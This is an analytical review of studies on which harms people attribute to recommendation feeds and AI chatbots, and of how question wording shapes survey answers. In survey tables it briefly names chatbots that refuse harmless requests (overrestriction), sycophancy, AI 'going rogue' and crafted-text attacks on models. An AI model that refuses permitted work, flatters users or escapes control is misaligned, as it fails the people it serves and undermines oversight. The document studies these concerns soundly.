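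Knowing more about algorithms may not make users more likely to act against misinformation. *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents rated how aware they were of 16 statements about algorithms, such as that platforms use them to encourage clicking. Those with higher scores had less confidence in the accuracy and balance of what they saw on social media (a correlation of −0.40). Under the deficit model, which attributes concern to a lack of knowledge, they would have had more confidence. Respondents with higher scores were also less likely to say that they would act against misinformation, for instance by reporting it or posting a rebuttal (−0.23).

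The second of these correlations is weak, with awareness accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's intentions (the correlation squared). Chung also reports that people who knew more were less willing to seek out opposing views, but this depends on the statistical model. The simple correlation was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, and an ordinary regression found no significant link either. The link appears only in a model in which awareness makes people feel that their feed is narrow, and that feeling discourages them from looking further. The study measured self-reported knowledge and intentions, not actual knowledge and behaviour.

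Chung suggests that well-informed users become cynical and stop trying, though the survey did not measure cynicism. At least some of them may instead hold back because they understand how the platform ranks posts. The survey's list of actions included leaving a comment to warn others. On a platform that ranks posts partly by how many comments they are likely to attract, such a warning may help the falsehood spread. A user who knows this has a good reason not to comment, though not a reason to avoid reporting the post.

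Heavier users in Chung's sample scored lower on awareness. In the Champaign study ten years earlier, people who knew about the filter used Facebook more, opening it 27 times a day on average, compared with about seven for the rest. Chung's explanation is that people who grew up with ranked feeds take them for granted, which is plausible. But the studies also measured different things. The Champaign study measured whether people had noticed that a filter existed, while Chung's measured how well people thought they understood it.

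Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, studied people who may have more at stake. In 2024 they held seven workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. Participants placed their experiences on a board by frequency and effect on well-being, then designed a platform they would prefer.

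The researchers use the term "entanglement" for users' inability to clearly connect what they do, what their feed then shows them, and how they end up feeling. A person might watch a video to the end because it upset her, get more like it, feel worse, and not know which of her actions was responsible. The analysis builds on the design researcher Don Norman's distinction between the difficulty of getting a system to do what one wants and the difficulty of working out what it has done. The participants' designs let users explain why they had engaged with a post, limit how much they consumed and state directly what they wanted to see.

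These workshops can't show that feeds made anyone's condition worse, and the organisers had asked specifically about well-being. They do illustrate why folk theories are hard to test. Someone who clicks "like" on fewer sad posts for a week and then feels better can't tell whether the feed changed or whether she would have felt better anyway.

### Chatbots and the failures people name

Users can notice problems more easily in a chatbot than in a feed, because they can read an answer and sometimes see that it is wrong. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) examines which failures people think of when they use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. It uses 12 "failure modes", recurring ways in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm or a risk of harm, from an earlier taxonomy based largely on reported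 incidents. Some, like hallucination (false statements presented as fact), appear in the output. Others arise earlier, when a company gathers training data without consent or releases a product without explaining its limits.

The team wrote 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso and recruited 960 Americans through Prolific in August 2025. Each participant read one scenario. Half read only about a task, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong (the recipe contained a cereal with nuts) and rated how likely that was. Everyone then described a possible consequence. About 20 people saw each of the 48 versions.

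Eight experts checked which failure mode each scenario represented. Each had taken a graduate course in responsible AI or published a peer-reviewed paper on it. Five were PhD students, two were master's students and one was an assistant professor. Four of them judged each scenario. They first chose failure modes from a list of 14, then read the researchers' answer and the reason for it, and said whether they found it plausible. At least three of the four found it plausible in 21 of the 24 scenarios. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because people tend to accept a reasonable explanation when they are given one. For four scenarios, at least three experts had initially chosen a failure mode other than the researchers' answer, which the team recorded as a second plausible answer.

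When participants wrote what could go wrong, 27.8 per cent of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7 per cent mentioned hallucination. When they explained their opinion of generative AI's capabilities before seeing any scenario, only 10.5 per cent of the explanations mentioned poor output and 15.3 per cent mentioned hallucination, while 54.8 per cent were entirely positive. Participants rarely brought up problems with data collection, malicious use, uses that developers had not foreseen, or companies' silence about a system's limits.

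When people read about a failure and judged how likely it was, they rated human misuse highest, although they named other failures more often. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays called it very likely.

The sample was unusually familiar with the technology. Some 93 per cent had used generative AI, and 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. The few non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did, and one wrote that generative AI was "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". A sample with more non-users might therefore have picked up concerns that this one missed.

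### Ignorance, or another way of dividing up the problem?

Li and colleagues conclude that people can use generative AI competently without knowing how companies develop it. Some answers support this, such as one participant's mistaken description of AI as "non biased and fact based".

But failing to mention something is different from not knowing it. The question was what could go wrong "in a scenario like this". A person who imagines looking up fun places to visit will think of a wrong address, because that is what would spoil the afternoon. Whatever the company did to obtain its data happened long before. The consequences that participants named in the three data-collection scenarios show how much depended on what they had in front of them:

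| Task | Failure | Most common consequences named by those who read only the task | Most common consequence named by those who also read the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a current event | Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled article | Trouble at school or university (11 people); false beliefs (4) | Financial loss (8) |
| Find addresses of fun places nearby | Waso gives a real person's name and contact details | Lost time (8); injury (4) | Disclosure of personal data (10) |
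| Plan a long weekend | Waso remarks that the user hasn't travelled for months | Lost time (18) | Lack of control over one's own data (7) |

Li and colleagues report that people tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. Three scenarios were exceptions. In those, hardly anyone raised the privacy problem unprompted, but many participants recognised it once they saw a sign of how the chatbot handled data.

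Other answers from the same survey also suggest that people may leave an early-stage failure out of one answer but mention it in another. The researchers wrote no scenario about the resources that AI consumes, since that failure mode seldom shows up in a single conversation. Yet 11.6 per cent of participants mentioned the environment when asked for their opinions of generative AI's overall impact. When asked who should deal with potential harms, some participants called on governments and AI companies to address data collection.

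Users also seem to group problems by their effects on people, while the experts' scheme groups them by cause, much as Saurwein and Spencer-Smith sorted harms by mechanism. The scheme puts Waso's failure to find an African country beginning with K and its dangerous recipe under the same failure mode, a lack of common sense. Participants associated the first with false beliefs and the second with injury.

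The line between the two schemes isn't sharp, even for specialists. The researchers first classified the paywalled article as poor output because it got in the way of the user's research. At least three of the four experts who judged it saw a data-collection problem, and the team reclassified it. A participant who made the researchers' original choice would then have appeared to miss the failure.

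Ignorance probably explains some of the gap, but the survey can't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to tell people how companies collect training data, then ask whether they already knew and whether they object. People who knew and object share the experts' concern but left it out of their answers, while those who knew and don't mind disagree with the experts about what counts as a failure.

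## Which harms users name, by method of asking

People may leave a concern out of one answer and raise it in another, so a single ranking is weak evidence of what worries them most. Researchers have compiled these rankings from a public consultation, interviews, questionnaires and unprompted posts, and each method misses different people. Some of the studies are about social media and others about AI in general, so their categories don't match exactly. A concern that recurs despite these differences probably depends less on the method used.

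### A consultation about recommendation algorithms

From June to September 2020, the European Commission held an open consultation on what became the Digital Services Act. It received 2,863 valid responses from citizens, civil society groups, companies and lobby groups, some based outside Europe. The Commission asked two open-ended questions about recommendation algorithms: whether people could find out enough about why a platform recommended something to them, and what measures were necessary.

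Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed the answers to both questions together, using Google Translate for those not in English, and counted the harms and threats that respondents brought up:

| Harm or threat | Times coded |
|---|---|
| False or misleading information, and hate speech | 697 |
| Posts or products that are illegal, harmful or offensive | 41 |
| Bias and discrimination by algorithms | 31 |
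| Damage to democracy and elections, including polarisation | 26 |
| Amplifying whatever stirs emotion and keeps people engaged | 21 |
| Market power of the largest technology companies | 21 |
| Breaches of copyright and other intellectual property rights | 20 |
| Preferential ranking and promotion for commercial reasons | 16 |
| Extremism and radicalisation | 11 |
| Failure of the EU's rules on platforms' dealings with businesses | 7 |
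| Failure of the EU's data protection law | 4 |
| Failure of the e-commerce directive | 2 |
| Consumerism and climate change | 1 |

The first row accounts for more than three quarters of the total, but many of those answers were identical. The duplicates were in English and especially in German and French, and Ruohonen suspects an online campaign. Hundreds of the answers were original, though there is no exact count. The size of the lead therefore means very little, but the ranking is fairly reliable, because even if nine in ten of the 697 answers were copies, the remaining 70 or so would still outnumber the 41 in second place.

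Neither question asked about harms. The first invited complaints about secrecy, and 583 answers said there was not enough information, while 58 said there was at least some. The second asked for remedies, which suits problems that a law could plausibly fix. People who spend too much time scrolling may not see that as a matter for legislation, so they may not have mentioned it. Respondents who wrote about disinformation most often wanted the EU to outlaw amplifying it and making money from it, with criminal penalties for platforms.

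The table also leaves out privacy. Many respondents complained of tracking, and several believed that their phones were listening to them, but Ruohonen treats privacy as a separate theme and gives no count. The 31 mentions of bias include complaints about price discrimination, political bias and streaming services that neglect European films. Compulsive use has no row of its own, though some respondents blamed platforms' pursuit of engagement for keeping people addicted. A minority worried that action against disinformation would lead to censorship, and Ruohonen cites six such answers.

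Everyone in this sample had heard of a Commission consultation and was willing to answer questions about internet law, unlike most people who use a feed.

### Interviews with users of a chatbot

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It also asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values, and adapted its follow-up questions to the replies. Software based on Claude then sorted the answers, and one interview could count towards several concerns.

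| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing skills or the habit of thinking) | 16.3% |
| Governance | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
| Overrestriction (AI that refuses or filters too much) | 11.7% |
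| Well-being and dependency | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy (AI that agrees too readily) | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |

Less common concerns were bias and discrimination (5 per cent), intellectual property (4 per cent), environmental costs (4 per cent), harm to children and vulnerable groups (3 per cent), damage to democracy (3 per cent) and geopolitics (2 per cent). About 11 per cent of respondents had no concerns, and the average across all respondents was 2.3 concerns.

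This ranking mixes harms that users have seen with harms they expect. In a second analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic separated the two and counted any substantial mention of certain problems. Of all respondents, 37 per cent complained that AI's unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 29 per cent had seen this happen. For economic displacement, 4 per cent had seen it and 14 per cent expected it. For cognitive atrophy, the figures were 8 and 9 per cent. Unreliability comes first partly because anyone who uses a chatbot for long will catch it making a mistake.

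Unreliability was the most common concern, but concern about jobs and the economy best predicted people's general opinion of AI. Many people who mentioned unreliability also mentioned something else, so it may often have been an annoyance rather than their main objection.

Concerns also varied by region. In Western Europe, 17 per cent of respondents raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7 per cent in East Asia. Concern about cognitive atrophy was unusually common in East Asia, at 18 per cent. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18 per cent had no concerns, about twice the share in North America. A worldwide ranking therefore depends on where the respondents live, and nearly half of the respondents in this sample lived in North America or Western Europe.

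The sample includes no one who rejects AI or who tried a chatbot and gave up on it. The interviewer asked about hopes before it asked about fears, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led people to dwell on the positive. But the sample does include many people who have pushed a chatbot to its limits, which probably explains why overrestriction appears on this list.

### Surveys of Americans

Anthropic (2026) has also surveyed the general public, including people who do not use AI. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them personally, and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale.

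Job loss was the most common concern, at 64 per cent, followed by cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56 per cent and misinformation at 52 per cent. Most respondents were "not worried" about each of the other 17 harms, which included criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue", though at least a quarter had some concern about each. Job loss was the top concern among both Democrats and Republicans and in every state, ranging from 57 per cent in Mississippi to 71 per cent in Iowa.

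"Worried" here includes everyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second point on the scale, or anything above it. The percentages therefore measure how widespread a worry is, not how strong it is.

Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent were worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of people who didn't use it at all. Dependency worried 46 per cent of the daily users and 62 per cent of people who never used AI at work. The interviews with Claude users therefore probably understate both concerns, at least for the United States.

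Anthropic calls the fear of dependency mostly anticipatory. Only about a fifth of those who worried about it expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. But people who aren't dependent themselves can worry about others becoming dependent. Teachers were among the most worried occupations, presumably because of their students, and a question about disruption to their own lives doesn't measure that worry.

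A smaller survey produced a different order. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports on 1,519 American adults who rated their concern about several AI issues in September 2025. At least "somewhat concerned" were:

- 86 per cent about misinformation in AI output;
- 82 per cent about AI taking jobs;
- 81 per cent about bias in AI training and output;
- 67 per cent about humans developing relationships with AI.

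The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the order of jobs and bias could easily be reversed. The results again depend on the threshold for concern, and the figure for misinformation would be 58 per cent if only "very" and "extremely" concerned respondents counted.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to answer in their own words: "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" The polling company sorted the answers into 11 groups:

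| Main concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
| Malicious use | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Job displacement and social or economic impact | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Biased programming and output | 7% |
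| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Educational impacts and cheating | 1% |

Civiqs counted each person once, under the concern they expressed most strongly, so the shares add up to 100%. A respondent who complained at length about hallucinations and briefly about jobs does not appear under jobs, and a concern that many people hold as their second or third will look rare. Civiqs also excluded the small group who saw no danger or were unsure, so these are shares of people who consider AI unsafe in some way.

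The top category includes both chatbots that give users wrong answers and falsehoods that spread through society with AI's help, which a researcher might treat as separate problems. The deepfake category also includes some of the second problem. If Civiqs had separated the two, malicious use might have come first.

The figures for jobs and bias, 9 and 7 per cent, are far below the 82 and 81 per cent that Verasight found the following month. Public opinion did not change that much in a few weeks, so nearly all of the difference must come from how the two companies asked the question and counted the answers. The Anthropic and Civiqs surveys used online panels, which leave out people without internet access.

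### Complaints on Reddit

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, studied what people write about AI when no researcher has asked them. They used posts from January 2025 to June 2026 on Reddit, a website made up of discussion forums on particular subjects. Nobody could read millions of posts, so the team, most of whom work at Google, had a Google language model sort them and checked samples by hand. The sorting took four steps:

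1. The researchers labelled 124 posts by hand and wrote instructions for recognising a post about harm from AI. The model used these to find the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of such posts. After refining the instructions on another 310 posts, the team ran 5.7 million posts from those forums through the model, which kept 575,000.
2. The model summarised each post in two or three sentences.
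3. It broke the summaries down into short phrases, such as "black box user experience", and merged 1.6 million of these into 43,000. It then organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy to imitate.
4. It reread every post and assigned all the labels that it was at least 70 per cent certain of.

| Category | Share of posts | Largest subcategory |
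|---|---|---|
| Frustration and dissatisfaction | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | 16% | Failure to follow instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Moderation, bans and lack of appeal | 14% | Over-moderation |
| Privacy violations | 13% | Exposure of personal data |
| Bias and unfairness | 12% | Management of gig workers by algorithm |
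| Financial harm | 11% | Job loss |
| Failures of AI agents, devices and vehicles | 9% | Malfunctioning devices |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Attacks that trick a model with crafted text |
| Intellectual property | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles |

Another 4 per cent of posts were labelled "Other". The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because posts could have several labels, and people who describe some other harm are often frustrated as well. Many posts in the top category are routine complaints about a product.

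The first step made the most mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and found that 70 per cent were about harm from AI. At that rate, over 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not. The team expected the last step to filter these out, but the "Other" category contains fewer than 22,000 posts, so most of them are probably still in the counts.

The researchers also checked 50 rejected posts, and their figures imply that one of these should have been kept. From the combined sample of 100 they calculate a recall of 97 per cent, meaning that the model found 97 per cent of the relevant posts. But the sample contained equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, whereas in the full collection the model rejected nine posts for every one it kept. Adjusting for this gives

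correctly kept ≈ 0.70 × 575,000 ≈ 402,000

wrongly rejected ≈ 0.02 × 5,180,000 ≈ 104,000

recall ≈ 402,000 ÷ (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 0.80

A single miss in 50 is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but the model probably missed more than 3 per cent of the relevant posts.

The later steps were more accurate. Of 100 summaries, 93 described a harm that was in the post. Two researchers reviewed the final labels for 60 posts and agreed on 72 per cent of their judgements. After settling their differences, they accepted 89 per cent of the model's labels. They did not measure how often the model missed a label it should have assigned. With errors of this size, the order of the categories between 11 and 16 per cent means little. Frustration's lead and the low positions of cybersecurity and intellectual property are more reliable.

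The subcategories are often more informative than the categories. About half of the posts on bias and unfairness are by or about gig workers, such as a driver who accepted an order at 2.45 pm and was told to collect it by 2.43. Discrimination by race, sex or age and discrimination in hiring together make up under 2 per cent of all posts. Job loss appears in 4 per cent, over-moderation in 4 per cent, AI addiction and over-reliance in 3 per cent, and political disinformation in 0.4 per cent.

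The filtering rules partly explain these low figures. Rowe and colleagues kept posts about hypothetical harms only if the writer clearly expressed distress, so a calm prediction that AI will cause mass unemployment would not count, but a report of a lost file would. In over 70 per cent of the posts, the writer was the person affected.

Two of the researchers then compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Reddit users did write about these subjects, but too rarely for a category to form. A concentration of power is hard to tie to a specific event. When asked, 4 per cent of the Claude users did bring up the environment.

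The Reddit posts described harms that the MIT list lacks, including grief over the loss of an AI companion and employers forcing staff to use AI before it works well enough. The 8,477 posts about grief peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers also excluded comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, so the data leave out users who wrote only a brief complaint, such as "it banned me again, no reason given".

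### Harms from social media

The studies of AI have little to say about feeds. For *Youth Perspectives on Social Media Harms*, researchers collected 901 first-person accounts of recent harms from people aged 18 to 22 in the UK and the US. They distinguished harms by source:

- the young person's own behaviour, such as compulsive use or comparing oneself with others;
- content, such as graphic or heavily curated posts;
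- features of the platform, such as what its algorithm shows people;
- other people's behaviour, such as bullying and scams.

The young people most often reported harms from their own behaviour and from content, and less often harms from other people's behaviour. Because the researchers asked for accounts of harm, the numbers can't show how many young people experience no harm.

The division between the young person's behaviour and the platform's features is debatable. Compulsive use is in the first group, but a regulator might put it in the second and blame the feed's design. Young people often connect the two. Those in *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* attributed their experiences less to individual posts than to what the algorithm repeatedly showed them, and described how this interacted with their mood.

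Such experiences are hard to put into a sentence. *Micro-narratives* compares an ordinary text box with a tool that helps people build an account step by step. Young participants were 4.5 times as likely to find the tool the easier way to capture their experience. The text boxes in most open-ended surveys may therefore favour harms that people already have a word for.

Murray, Larkin and colleagues (2026) used a closed format in *Exploring public perceptions of social media*. They asked 968 people in the UK how far they agreed with each of 68 positive and negative characteristics of social media, drawn from earlier research. Among the negative ones, participants agreed most strongly that social media is addictive, spreads misinformation and is time-consuming. According to Greater Birmingham Chambers' *Study highlights public confusion about the term ‘social media’* (2026), participants also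 agreed that it disrupts sleep, increases social comparison and leads to cyberbullying.

Because the list of harms came from published research, some agreement between the public and experts was built in. Participants could reject a harm that researchers had studied, but could not add one that researchers had missed. They could also agree that social media is addictive without being worried about it or affected by it. Answers to open-ended questions from 95 of the participants showed some of what the ratings left out. Younger participants wrote about mental health and productivity, but also about finding connection and support.

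In the preprint *Exploring Public Perceptions of Social Media*, Murray and colleagues describe their sample as representative of the UK public, which is doubtful. All the participants used social media, and half were aged 18 to 25, a far larger share than that age group has in the population. The paper calls this group adolescents, although nobody under 18 took part.

*Teen Talk* (2024) analyses 2,061 posts about social media that 1,038 people aged 15 to 17 wrote on a peer-support website. It reports that 58 per cent of the posts shared negative experiences or outcomes and 20 per cent mentioned positive ones, but the count it gives for negative posts, 1,095, is 53 per cent of the total. The balance among teenagers in general is likely to be more favourable, because people visit a support website when they need support.

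Adults name different harms when asked about children. In YouGov's *What do Britons think are the biggest harms of social media*, an AI interviewer asked British adults about the biggest harms to under-16s. They talked about pornography and violence, misinformation and extreme views, bullying, mental health, and the loss of social skills, and many also wanted companies to do more. YouGov gives no percentages. Bullying was prominent enough to be its own theme, whereas 18- to 22-year-olds rarely reported harm from other people's behaviour. The adults may have misjudged what happens online, but age may also explain the difference, because children could well suffer more bullying than students do.

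### Which results recur

The five main sources on AI can be compared by a concern's position within each column, but not by percentages across a row, because the sources counted concerns differently. Anthropic and Verasight counted everyone who was at least somewhat worried about an item on a list, Civiqs counted each person once, and the model could give a Reddit post any number of labels.

| Concern | Claude users, interviews | Civiqs, own words | Anthropic's survey, list | Verasight, list | Reddit posts |
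|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 26.7% | 21%, with misinformation | – | 86%, as "misinformation in AI output" | 16% |
| Misinformation or deepfakes | 13.6% | 8%, deepfakes and fraud only | 52% | – | 8% |
| Job loss | 22.3% | 9% | 64% | 82% | 4% |
| Dependence or loss of thinking skills | 16.3% | 11% | 56% | – | 3% |
| Privacy or surveillance | 13.1% | 7% | under 50% | – | 13% |
| Bias or discrimination | 5% | 7% | – | 81% | 12%, mostly gig work and recommendations |

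(A dash means that there is no comparable figure.)

Inaccurate output is the harm users name most consistently. It came first in the interviews and in the answers to Civiqs, and on Reddit it was second only to general frustration. Job loss ranks high when people think about the future but low when they describe what has happened to them. Dependence never ranks first in the studies of AI, but it appears in every one where it could come up, and people in the UK agreed strongly that social media is addictive. Dependence has the widest support across technologies and methods of any concern that users share with experts.

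Misinformation ranked first in the EU consultation and near the top of every other list that included it, yet hardly anyone on Reddit complained about political disinformation. One reason may be that people who have been deceived don't know it, so they don't report it.

Few people mention discrimination when they answer in their own words, unless the category also includes complaints such as those about gig workers' pay. It ranked third in the EU consultation but received only 31 of the 898 mentions, and 5 per cent of Claude users brought up bias. If a system mistreats mainly one group that makes up a tenth of the population, the harm is unlikely to top any ranking based on how many people mention it, however serious it is. Experts who rank harms by severity or by legal rights therefore have good reason to put discrimination higher.

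The samples also leave out many of the same people. Most participants were in the United States, the UK or another rich country, nearly all used the internet regularly, and children under 15 appear mainly through adults' fears for them. None of these studies has a separate category for posts that lose their audience without being removed. The closest category in the Reddit data is over-moderation, which includes chatbots that refuse harmless requests. If the nurse whose video got 40 views had taken part in any of these studies, her complaint would have been counted under a category about something else.

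## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

Bias drew far more concern when Verasight put it on a list than when Civiqs let people answer in their own words, but the two surveys differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of a question by giving one version to a random half of a sample and another version to the rest. Because only chance decides who gets which version, any difference in the answers beyond sampling error must come from the question. If a change of wording alters the answers even though the substance of the question is the same, researchers call this a framing effect.

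### Choosing from a list or answering freely

In *Wiki surveys*, a section of a textbook on social research, Salganik describes an experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979. Some respondents were asked what they would most prefer in a job and chose from a card listing five answers: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, or important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered a similar question without a card. Salganik and Levy (2012), in an article also called *Wiki surveys*, report that virtually everyone with the card chose one of the five answers, while nearly 60 per cent of those without it gave an answer that was not on the card.

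People who hear a list of answers can often still give their own, but few do. The Pew Research Center describes a poll about the 2008 US presidential election in which some respondents heard a list of five issues. Only 8 per cent of them named an issue that was not on the list, compared with 43 per cent of those who heard no list.

Listing an answer can also make it popular, even if few people would think of it themselves. When Schuman and Presser asked about the most important thing for children to learn, 61.5 per cent chose "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6 per cent gave that answer without one, according to Intropsych's *Other Problems with Polls*.

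Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people seldom have ready-made attitudes as specific as the ones surveys ask for. Instead, people hold a mix of ideas that are only partly consistent, and a question brings some of these to mind. On this view, a respondent who ticks "bias" on a list really does object to biased software, but thinks of other problems first when there is no list. We therefore can't conclude that most of the 61.5 per cent had no real opinion.

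Still, Geer (1991) found experimentally in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* that answers to open-ended questions do, on balance, reflect what matters to respondents. Not mentioning a problem is much weaker evidence of indifference, because someone may care about it and still leave it out.

Pew describes a compromise in which researchers first run a small pilot with an open-ended question, then build a list from the most common answers. This keeps researchers from overlooking what many people worry about, but a harm that affects one person in fifty will probably come up too rarely in the pilot to make the list.

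### Which problem, where and when

Free answers also depend on how a question directs people's attention. Since the 1930s, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country today. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, compared this question with three variants in September 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble. Each of 906 adults answered one version in their own words:

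| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

A politician going by answers to the first question could ignore the environment, but it was the public's top concern in answers to the last question. A telephone survey of 1,005 adults produced much the same reversal.

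Yeager and colleagues then tested 12 versions on 3,486 people to find out which words were responsible. Replacing "the country" with "the world" raised mentions of the environment by 10 percentage points, moving from the present to the future raised them by 6, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" raised them by another 2. Swapping "important" for "serious" made no detectable difference.

Surveys about AI also differ in wording and format. Civiqs asked in what ways AI *is* unsafe, while Anthropic's interviewer asked Claude users whether it *could* develop in ways contrary to their values. Job loss came up more often in the interviews, which may be partly because the question was about the future and partly because Civiqs counted only one concern per person.

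Answers also depend on whether a question is about the respondent or about everyone. In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking surveyed 403 Americans about AI. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that 55 per cent chose one of the two highest levels of concern about its effects on society, but only 35 per cent did so for its effects on their own lives. Forty-three per cent of participants were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves. The same people may therefore give different rankings when asked about personal worries and about dangers to society.

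### "Algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or "computer program"

Journalists and researchers use several names for software that makes or supports decisions. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the choice of name affects how people see the technology. In their first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each rated one of ten terms without reading any description of a system. Participants considered "artificial intelligence" less familiar, less controllable and more humanlike than a "computer program". They also thought it more capable than an "algorithm". The term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed and 14 per cent in how controllable it seemed.

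Some of this is reasonable, since a computer program might be nothing more than a calculator, so in their second experiment Langer and colleagues described the same system under different names. In one scenario, the system told a worker which machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated the worker's performance from the content and tone of his calls with customers. Some of the 622 participants read that "an algorithm" made the decision, while others read "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or one of three other terms. A further group read about a human manager.

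Overall, participants thought the decision fairer, and trusted it more, when the system making it was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But the term did not significantly affect their answers to seven questions about the fairness of the procedure. In the first experiment, the term also made no difference to whether people thought the system or a human would be better at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

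The effect of the wording also varied with the task. A system described as a "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris's calls and the worst for assigning him work. Researchers who want to compare a survey about "AI" with one about "algorithms" therefore can't correct for the difference in wording by adding a fixed number of points to one survey's results.

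Langer and colleagues suggest that differences in terminology may explain why some studies contradict each other, but terminology doesn't explain why their own replication contradicted an earlier study by Lee. Lee had found no significant difference between people's trust in an "algorithm" and in a human manager when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues also used the word "algorithm", but found that people trusted the algorithm less than the human manager. Something other than the name, possibly just chance, must have caused the discrepancy.

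Neither experiment was about feeds or moderation, where the name may affect which system people think of. The nurse whose video reached 40 people might answer a question about "AI" by describing a chatbot. The classifier that demoted her video is also AI, but she couldn't have known that from her screen.

### What people have just read

Many surveys and experiments give respondents something to read before asking about their concerns. The reading could make one danger so prominent that respondents forget the others. Critics have long made a similar complaint about public debate, where they say warnings that AI might wipe out humanity distract people from discrimination, misinformation and other current harms.

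*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

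This is good evidence that worrying more about one risk doesn't automatically make people worry less about another. But the result depends on how the researchers measured concern. When people rate each risk separately, they can be very worried about all of them. If they had to name only the most important risk, everyone who switched to extinction would stop naming another, and concern about present harms would appear to fall even if nobody cared less about those harms.

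Parliaments and regulators have limited time and money, so they are more like a respondent who can name only one risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to find ways to mobilise the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. A pollster who introduces a questionnaire with the same examples may get the same increase without meaning to.

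### Short and long descriptions of the same harms

The Clearer Thinking survey included an experiment on how much detail respondents receive. The team collected common worries about AI from the internet and from their own experience, and reduced them to a list of 16. Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). A group of 200 read a one-sentence definition of each concern. The other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The list, from most to least concerning on average, was:

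1. Misinformation, including deepfakes
2. Scams and manipulation of individuals
3. Authoritarian control
4. Job losses
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Giving more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. People secretly using AI
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
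16. Suffering of AI systems

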